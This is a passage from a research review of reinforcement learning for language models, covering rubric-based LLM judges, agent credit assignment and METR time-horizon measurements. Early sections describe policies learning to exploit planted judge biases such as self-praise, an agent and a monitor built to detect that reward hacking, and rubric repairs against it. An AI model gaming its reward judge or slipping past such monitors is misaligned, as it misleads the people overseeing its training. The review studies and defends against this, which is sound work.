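Shortcuts that are harder to produce seem to spread more slowly after the policy finds them. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the others. The format was also the slowest to spread. On VerInstruct, its frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

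Self-praise was the last bias the policies found and did the most damage. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the score was 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a planted bias, and 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus. The HealthBench scores, in the same order, were 42.8%, 47.4% and 36.1%. Because policies can find a bias late in training, a run that looks safe after 100 or 200 steps can still leave the model worse than it was before training.

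Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect exploitation from training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, then measures how often it appears at more and more closely spaced steps. Its best version's estimate of when exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run. A simpler monitor that read reasoning traces and answers at 16 fixed steps found nothing in three of the six runs. Planted features such as stock phrases are easy to count, so the agent might have more trouble with a policy that exploits a judge's leniency towards incomplete answers.

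### The case for cheap judges

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. The "verifiers" in the title are language model judges. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on HealthBench and on the finance and law questions in PRBench, using up to 12 different judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained policies. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-weight model on difficult HealthBench questions:

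| Judge used in training | Agreement with the frontier judges (F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| None (untrained model) | | 0.16 |

F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that were right with the share of deserving responses that it passed. Most of the judges produced a large improvement, but judges with higher agreement did not always produce better policies. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the more careful setup used for the final grading. Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point lower on average than those trained with the best judge in each comparison. The researchers picked Gemma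 after seeing the results, so another project could not count on choosing as well.

Distinguishing random errors from exploitable ones might reconcile this with the other studies. The calculations for a single task showed that random errors mainly slow learning, while errors that a policy can repeat give it something else to optimize. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this account, in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards for programming tasks lowered performance by only about one point.

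But the distinction does not explain the results with cheap judges. Those judges are real language models, like those in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so their errors are probably systematic too. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether their policies exploited the judges' errors.

The design of the experiments explains more. An inexpensive judge can still be strong. GPT-OSS-120B, one of Plesner and colleagues' inexpensive judges, is the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is not among the 12 judges that Plesner and colleagues used.

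Training was also much shorter. The HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps and used 96,000 rollouts, and the PRBench results come from about 50 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about a million rollouts, and their weak-judge policy trailed the strong-judge one on HealthBench by 1.2 points at step 100 but by 3.9 at step 450. In CHERRL, four of the six policies began exploiting their bias after step 100. The comparison is rough because steps differ in size between the studies, but a short run could easily end before exploitation does much harm.

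The final grading also used the rubrics, so it could not measure anything they left out. In the PRBench runs, average answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and by the end at least 35% of answers were cut off. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this growth was useful detail or exploitation.

Even short runs sometimes failed. Qwen3-8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, but training against it left policies of all three sizes below their starting scores. The cause is unknown. When the smallest policy trained with LFM2 24B as the judge, its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. Measuring agreement before training can identify some very poor judges, but it does not guarantee that a judge is safe to train against. The study supports using a well-chosen cheap judge for a short run, but does not establish how well such judges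 work in longer runs.

### Stronger judges and changing rubrics

The most direct remedy for judge failure is to use a stronger judge. Across Mahmoud and colleagues' four runs, a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining drop is consistent with omissions in the rubrics, which the stronger judge could not correct.

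*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge and varies the rubric instead. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria for each prompt. The judge scores all rollouts for that prompt on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy list to satisfy a criterion about organization then earns credit for the list only when the rubric still includes that criterion.

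Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes the average advantage only by a constant factor. What it adds is noise, with a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

where f is the chance of dropping a criterion and c_k is the answer's lead over the group average on criterion k, in weighted points. Suppose an answer leads by 4 points in total and f is 0.5. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the standard deviation of the noise is 2. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is 1. Dropout should therefore slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

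They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regraded them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. For the 8-billion-weight model without dropout, Claude's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. These are Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench, hard questions (%) | ResearchQA (%) |
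|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping about 60% lowered the HealthBench score to 27.7%, probably because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria state it and each is independently dropped with a 50% chance, the requirement is removed entirely only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It reportedly raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

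Some of these differences may be due to chance, because nearly all the results come from single runs. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4-billion-weight medical model with 50% dropout, and it scored 26.2% and 23.1% in the two runs. The model without dropout scored 23.2%. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be due to chance.

Dropout slows exploitation but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-weight model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. On HealthBench, the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected made up 37.2% of all criteria with dropout, compared with 40.4% without it. Removing criteria at random does not correct the judge's errors or add criteria that the rubric lacks.

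### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions in the rubric before training starts. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model writes a rubric and then attacks it by writing an answer that earns full marks but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

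In one example, the user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for the continent. The method also makes vague criteria more specific. One rubric required a definition of convergence but didn't specify what a correct definition must contain, so a wrong one passed. Clearer criteria may also prevent some judge errors.

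The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Counting ties as half, the better answer scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. This share was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a defective answer. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement did not come from much longer rubrics.

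They then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts with rubrics from different methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 15.6% before training, 22.8% after training with the best competing rubrics, and 24.3% with RubricArmor's. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the lead over the best competitor was only 0.3 points.

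The length adjustment makes it less likely that the policies won simply by writing more, but the wins are still only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The attacker can find only the defects it tests for, and if the judge that confirms those defects makes a mistake, the mistake can end up in the revised rubric. A weak judge can also misapply a repaired rubric during training.

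## Experiments that train agents over many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that feedback from an environment might let reinforcement learning take a model past the limit they had found on single-answer problems. Pass@k alone cannot test this, because an agent may fail from having too few attempts or too few turns in each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can last at most T turns.

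### More attempts

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. They then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five turns per attempt. In the harder questions, the second search depends on the result of the first. For example, an agent has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 5 that the base model never solved, and failed on 1 that the base model solved.

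This is weak evidence of new ability. On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the trained model also gained 3 and lost 3, so counts this small can vary by chance. The comparison with imitation is clearer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on worked solutions to the same 200 questions, and it gained 3 of the harder test questions but lost 7. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 9 questions that the fine-tuned copy never solved, and the fine-tuned copy solved 1 that the other model never did.

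In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO, on several kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises it. BFCL covers tool calls, InterCode-SQL covers database queries, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line work.

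The trained models did better than their base models at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. The same was true with two other update rules and with two models from outside the Qwen3 family. In the single-answer studies, base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. The agents' base models could still catch up beyond 128 attempts, but the tests showed no sign of it.

### Fewer turns

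The trained models' lead depended on how many turns they were allowed. These are the shares of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts, in percent:

| Task (full turn limit) | Base, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
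| BFCL (24) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

Training added 7 to 20 points when all turns were available, but with a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the base model on all four tasks.

Tight limits make some tasks impossible, but that does not explain the reversal. An agent can in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks with a single submission. For FrozenLake and BFCL, Zhu and colleagues used shortest paths and reference solutions to estimate how many tasks remained solvable, and both models solved far fewer. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. Every rollout in standard training had the full limit, so the policy never learned what to do with a small one, even though the prompt included the number of turns left.

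### Recovery from errors

To see whether training had improved individual decisions, Zhu and colleagues put the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. Half of the situations came from the base model's rollouts and half from the trained model's. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they measured the share of unit tests that the next program passed.

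The trained model's actions were better than the base model's in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. It did worse early in a rollout and better towards the end.

The researchers then introduced errors. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a small model edited the program so that it passed fewer tests. After such an error, the trained model chose the better action 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. It also completed more tasks, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT.

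Zhu and colleagues call these artificial errors a proxy for real ones, but a smaller test with real errors gave a similar result. They collected 191 partial BFCL rollouts that ended in a faulty tool call, about half from each model. The trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. The training therefore seems to teach recovery from errors specifically, not just better decisions in general.

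The measures of step quality miss some ways a step can be useful. A program that fails more tests may still help the agent find the bug. In FrozenLake, the calculation gives no credit for choosing a safer route in case of later mistakes. Some low-scoring steps may have been reasonable for an agent with turns to spare.

### Plausible steps in improbable sequences

The trained model solves tasks that the base model misses in 128 attempts, which is puzzling if its single steps are no better. To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. On Terminal-Bench, the trained model's actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20 under the base model, only slightly higher than the 10.25 for the base model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

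Small differences in the probability of each step multiply over a rollout. If the base model is half as likely as the trained model to take each of 50 steps, it is about 10^15 times less likely to produce the whole sequence. The trained model's successful rollouts had a total log-probability about 228 higher under the trained model than under the base model. For the base model's successful rollouts, the difference was 26. Longer texts give larger totals, so the researchers also compared pairs of similar length, and a gap of 186 remained.

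These figures are for the exact wording, including the reasoning before each action. The base model might carry out the same plan in different words, so these figures exaggerate how unlikely it is to carry out the plan. They do show that a model can be capable of every step in a solution and still almost never take them all in a row.

Zhu and colleagues also found that step quality fell during training, as measured on a fixed set of 512 situations. In DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. FrozenLake showed a similar trend. The outcome reward allows this because a program that passes on the fifth submission earns as much as one that passes on the first. However, the situations all came from the base model's rollouts, so part of the decline may be in situations that the trained policy rarely encounters.

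A weaker first attempt matters little when the agent can try again, but it matters more for payments or database changes, which the agent may be unable to undo.

### Varying the turn limit

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, changes only the turn limit. For each group of rollouts, it randomly picks a limit of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full turn limit, and states it in the prompt. A rollout that runs out of turns gets no reward. Short limits favor good early decisions, while long ones give the agent room to practice recovering from mistakes.

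Across four tasks, two model sizes and three update rules, BudgetMix raised success over standard training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and 1.3 with all of them. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the base model's 42.8%. Step quality stayed level or improved slightly during training.

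The average turn limit is about 55% of the full limit, so training with BudgetMix should not take more compute. But the model was told its exact limit in both training and testing. Users often can't say in advance how many turns a task should take, and the experiment does not show how the model behaves without a stated limit.

### One failed search, scored in five ways

When combined with GRPO, BudgetMix still gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. Credit assignment methods try to distinguish between turns, and an invented example shows how these methods differ. An agent has to find the city where a film's director was born. In one rollout, it searches for the film, opens the page of a remake by mistake, goes back, opens the right page, opens the director's biography, and then answers with the city where the director died. A second rollout makes no detour and answers correctly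 on its fourth turn.

With one failed and one successful rollout, GRPO gives every turn of the failed rollout an advantage of −1. The other columns show the credit each method would calculate for a single turn. The first three methods weight this credit and add it to the −1.

| Turn in the failed rollout | Whole rollout (GRPO) | Shared states (GiGPO) | Milestones (BEACON) | Answer probability (TRACE) | Accurate value model |
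|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the film | −1 | −0.43 | −0.09 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 2. Opens the remake's page | −1 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3. Goes back to the results | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 4. Opens the right film's page | −1 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.69 | +0.25 |
| 5. Opens the biography | −1 | −0.48 | 0 | +1.39 | +0.30 |
| 6. Gives the wrong city | −1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

The last two columns depend on invented estimates of the agent's progress. The columns use different scales, so only the pattern within each one is meaningful.

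### Comparing actions at shared states

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, proposed GiGPO, which looks for moments when rollouts of the same task reached an identical state, such as the same web page. It then compares what followed each action taken there:

$$A_t=A^{\text{rollout}}+\omega\,\big(R_t-\bar R_{s_t}\big)$$

R_t is the final reward, reduced by a fixed percentage for every turn between the action and the end. The second term subtracts the average of R at the same state s_t, and ω, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of this comparison. One version also divides by the standard deviation.

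In the example, the reduction is 5% per turn. The agent acts on the results page three times, twice in the failed rollout and once in the successful one. The values of R are 0, 0 and 0.90, which average 0.30. Subtracting this average gives opening the right page a score of −0.30 in the failed rollout and +0.60 in the successful one. If the failed rollout had ended with the right answer, GiGPO would have ranked its two clicks correctly, because R would have been 0.81 for the remake and 0.90 for the right page.

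Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld when trained with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. On WebShop it reached between 65.0% and 67.4%, depending on the version of GiGPO, compared with 56.8% with GRPO. The method needs no extra rollouts or second model, and its calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of 363 seconds.

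GiGPO's weakness is that it judges each action by the single continuation that followed it. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the same decision receives both positive and negative credit, and proposes ConCal to reduce these conflicts. When several rollouts take the same action from the same state, ConCal pools their continuations. In the example, this shrinks the gap between the two values for opening the right page from 0.90 to 0.10. ConCal's success rate was 3.4 points higher than GiGPO's on ALFWorld and 5.9 points higher on WebShop, again without extra rollouts.

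*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the balance between the two kinds of credit. It gives the comparison at shared states more weight when the model's response was unusually improbable, on the theory that such turns are more often real decisions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed balance. Shuffling the credit weights among the turns of each rollout lowered the result to 88.5%. The researchers trained one model per setting and picked the checkpoint with the best test results, which inflates the scores.

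Gains also depend on how well each team ran its GRPO baseline. In later runs with the same 1.5-billion-weight model, quoted by Chen and colleagues, GRPO scored 71.4% on WebShop and GiGPO scored 73.8%. That lead is a fraction of the one Feng and colleagues had found. In the granularity experiments, whole-rollout credit alone reached 85.9% on ALFWorld, 13 points above Feng and colleagues' figure for GRPO. Longer training and the choice of checkpoint may account for much of that difference.

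### Milestones

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEACON, a method that uses subgoals instead of repeated states. A program detects milestones, such as picking up the right object or heating it, and these divide a rollout into segments. Each action in a completed segment earns a reward, and actions closer to the milestone earn more. BEACON then subtracts the average for all rollouts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure does not affect this part of the credit.

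In the example, the milestones are the right film's page and the biography. The failed rollout took four turns to reach the first milestone and the successful rollout took two, so most of the failed rollout's turns up to that point get slightly negative credit. Within a segment, a turn's credit depends only on its distance from the milestone, which is why the useful first search gets less credit than the click on the remake.

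Wang and colleagues found that 39% to 47% of GRPO's rollouts on ALFWorld reached at least one milestone but failed the task, so they earned the same reward as rollouts that achieved nothing. On long tasks, those whose shortest solution takes more than seven actions, BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time with the 1.5-billion-weight model, compared with 79.5% for GiGPO and 53.5% for GRPO. The baseline figures are identical to those Feng and colleagues reported for one type of chore, placing two objects, so the comparison covers a narrow set of tasks and probably reuses the earlier runs.

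The milestones seem to matter. Putting them at random positions lowered BEACON's average success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 74.2%, close to GRPO's 72.8%, while ignoring half of them lowered it to 82.8%. Without the whole-rollout credit, success fell to 23.4% because the policy learned to reach milestones in ways that ended in failure. BEACON needs no second model, but someone has to define the milestones for each environment, and GRPO doesn't get this information.

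### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimated progress from the probability of the correct answer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how probable the answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. If d_k is the answer's average negative log-probability per token after k turns, plus a small constant, the credit for the next turn is

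$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A turn that halves the remaining gap earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. In the example, the gap stays at 4 until the agent opens the right film's page, which cuts it to 2. The biography then cuts it to 0.5. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent cannot earn more credit by adding useless searches.

A search often helps only once the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore replaces each turn's credit with a weighted average of the credit for that turn and the next two. In the example, the click on the remake gets +0.18 for the progress that followed, but the useful first search still gets nothing, because the detour delayed the progress until more than two turns after it.

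Tao and colleagues trained search agents with up to 60 tool calls per rollout and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% with GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE. The corresponding scores for a 30-billion-parameter model were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%, but GSPO, another whole-rollout method, reached 39.7%. The models also improved on questions that required live web search. GiGPO-style credit assignment scored lower than GRPO, at 27.7% for the smaller model and 33.0% for the larger, probably because search histories rarely repeat exactly.

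TRACE requires one extra pass of the frozen model over each rollout. It works only when the training question has a short, known answer, which excludes most software projects and reports. The comparisons of its components come from single runs.

### Process reward models and value models

A process reward model scores each step directly, and a value model estimates the chance of success after each step. If the estimate in the example rises to 90% once the agent has the biography and falls to zero when it gives the wrong answer, the last turn gets nearly all the blame. No method in the table's other columns does this, but accurate estimates are hard to get.

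In mathematics, developers can label a step by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many succeed. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, explains that this is harder for agents because each continuation requires restoring the environment and running real tools. Whether a search was a good idea also depends on what it returns. One method in the survey, AgentPRM, instead learns its estimates from the change between successive turns, with a reported eightfold improvement in sample efficiency. Another, SWEET-RL, trains a critic that can see the correct answer, which is hidden from the agent.

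Zhu and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of per-action rewards matters. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value largely removed the weakness under tight turn limits. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10, but even this strong judge's ratings were not consistently useful as rewards, especially on BFCL.

Their results also allow a comparison of update rules, none of which they invented. With all turns available, GiGPO beat GRPO in only two of eight combinations of task and model size. PPO, which trains a value model alongside the policy, beat GRPO in four, all on FrozenLake and BFCL. For Qwen3-8B, PPO scored 85.0% on FrozenLake against GRPO's 78.0%, but 45.0% on database queries against 49.4%. Assigning credit more finely helps when the underlying estimates are good, but none of these methods reliably beats GRPO across different kinds of task.

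### Task length and model size

Most credit assignment methods have been tested on short tasks. According to Zhang, ALFWorld and WebShop usually take 5 to 20 turns, and WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, takes 10 to 30. Repairing software in SWE-bench takes 20 to more than 100 turns, and operating a desktop computer in OSWorld takes 50 to more than 100. In one SWE-bench setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

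Some newer experiments allow more steps. Zhu and colleagues allowed 50 turns on Terminal-Bench, where the trained models again led at every number of attempts, but their gains became inconsistent under tighter limits. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) deals with search histories too long for the model's context. When the context fills up, the agent replaces its history with a summary that cites the turns it considers important. Training compares these citations with those in other rollouts of the same task. A cited turn gets more credit if only successful rollouts cite a similar one, and a larger penalty if only failed rollouts do. In the example, both rollouts would probably cite the biography, so its credit would not change.

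Self-Credit beat the strongest competing method on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so the leads were about seven and five questions. The method also led by almost five points on two other sets of research tasks. All of these tasks involve searching for a single answer, which is different from changing a large program, where an early design decision can cause trouble 80 turns later.

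Small models in simple environments are useful because researchers can measure things they can't measure elsewhere. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move, which nobody can do for edits to a large codebase. Their experiments show that an outcome reward can raise success on whole tasks while individual decisions get no better or even worse. They cannot show how large this effect is in a frontier model, which makes better decisions to begin with and trains on a far wider range of tasks.

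The size of the gains is even less likely to carry over. Before training, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model completed 4.1% of ALFWorld's tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 60.3% without any training on them. Part of what the small model learned must have been how the environment works. The best score on ALFWorld is now above 98%, which also leaves little room to distinguish between methods.

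Most mistakes in these environments are also easy to recover from. A wrong program in DeepCoder-MT uses up one turn, and the error message helps with the next attempt. Trying something and repairing it afterwards is a good strategy there, and training reinforces it. An agent that will handle payments or live databases needs practice in environments where some mistakes end the task.

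## Tests of finished models on long tasks

Researchers can compare a small open model with its base model, but they can rarely do this with a frontier model. Most tests of frontier models therefore give the finished model a long task and record how far it gets. The result reflects the software around the model and everything that went into the model itself, not just the reinforcement learning.

### How METR measures a time horizon

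METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks and how METR measures their length. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

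METR then connects the model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's predicted success rate, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

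Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. If we take the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, s is 1 and the formula simplifies to 16 / (16 + t). It predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. If errors compounded at a constant rate, a model with the same 50% horizon would complete only 6% of the 64-hour tasks.

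Extending the same curve to higher reliability gives a 95% horizon of 51 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 10-minute figure therefore illustrates the formula and is not a measurement.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 16 hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the agent does not have an even chance on every 16-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with the mixed third.

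### Estimates and error ranges

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The first four rows of this table come from that release. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values may differ slightly from those shown here. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert.

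| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals for the last two models in the table overlap too much to show which is better. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For later models, Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's own capability index.

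METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

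The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days on the January 2026 tasks (interval 107 to 161 days) and every 165 days on the older tasks.

### Few long tasks and a sensitive curve

The wide error ranges come mainly from a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those. Metavert counts only 5 tasks of 16 hours or more. When a model solves nearly every task, METR has little evidence of where the model's limit lies. In a March note, METR (2026) adds that none of its tasks exceeds 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

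METR's January revision raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

The shape of the fitted curve is another source of error. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes in 2025 even though it solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The post objects to drawing broad conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

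Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. For longer tasks, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the rate at which models are improving may change even while the doubling time stays steady.

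In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because unreliability is the main problem with these systems. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Even if METR is right, the horizon at a high success rate could be a small fraction of the 50% horizon. A 50% failure rate may be acceptable when a test suite can identify the failures with little effort, but not when a person has to check 16 hours of work by hand.

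### From benchmark tasks to a laboratory's own work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people and has goals that change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when someone grades the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

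OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated share of research tasks inside the company that agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work and from 13% to 35% for tasks needing four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

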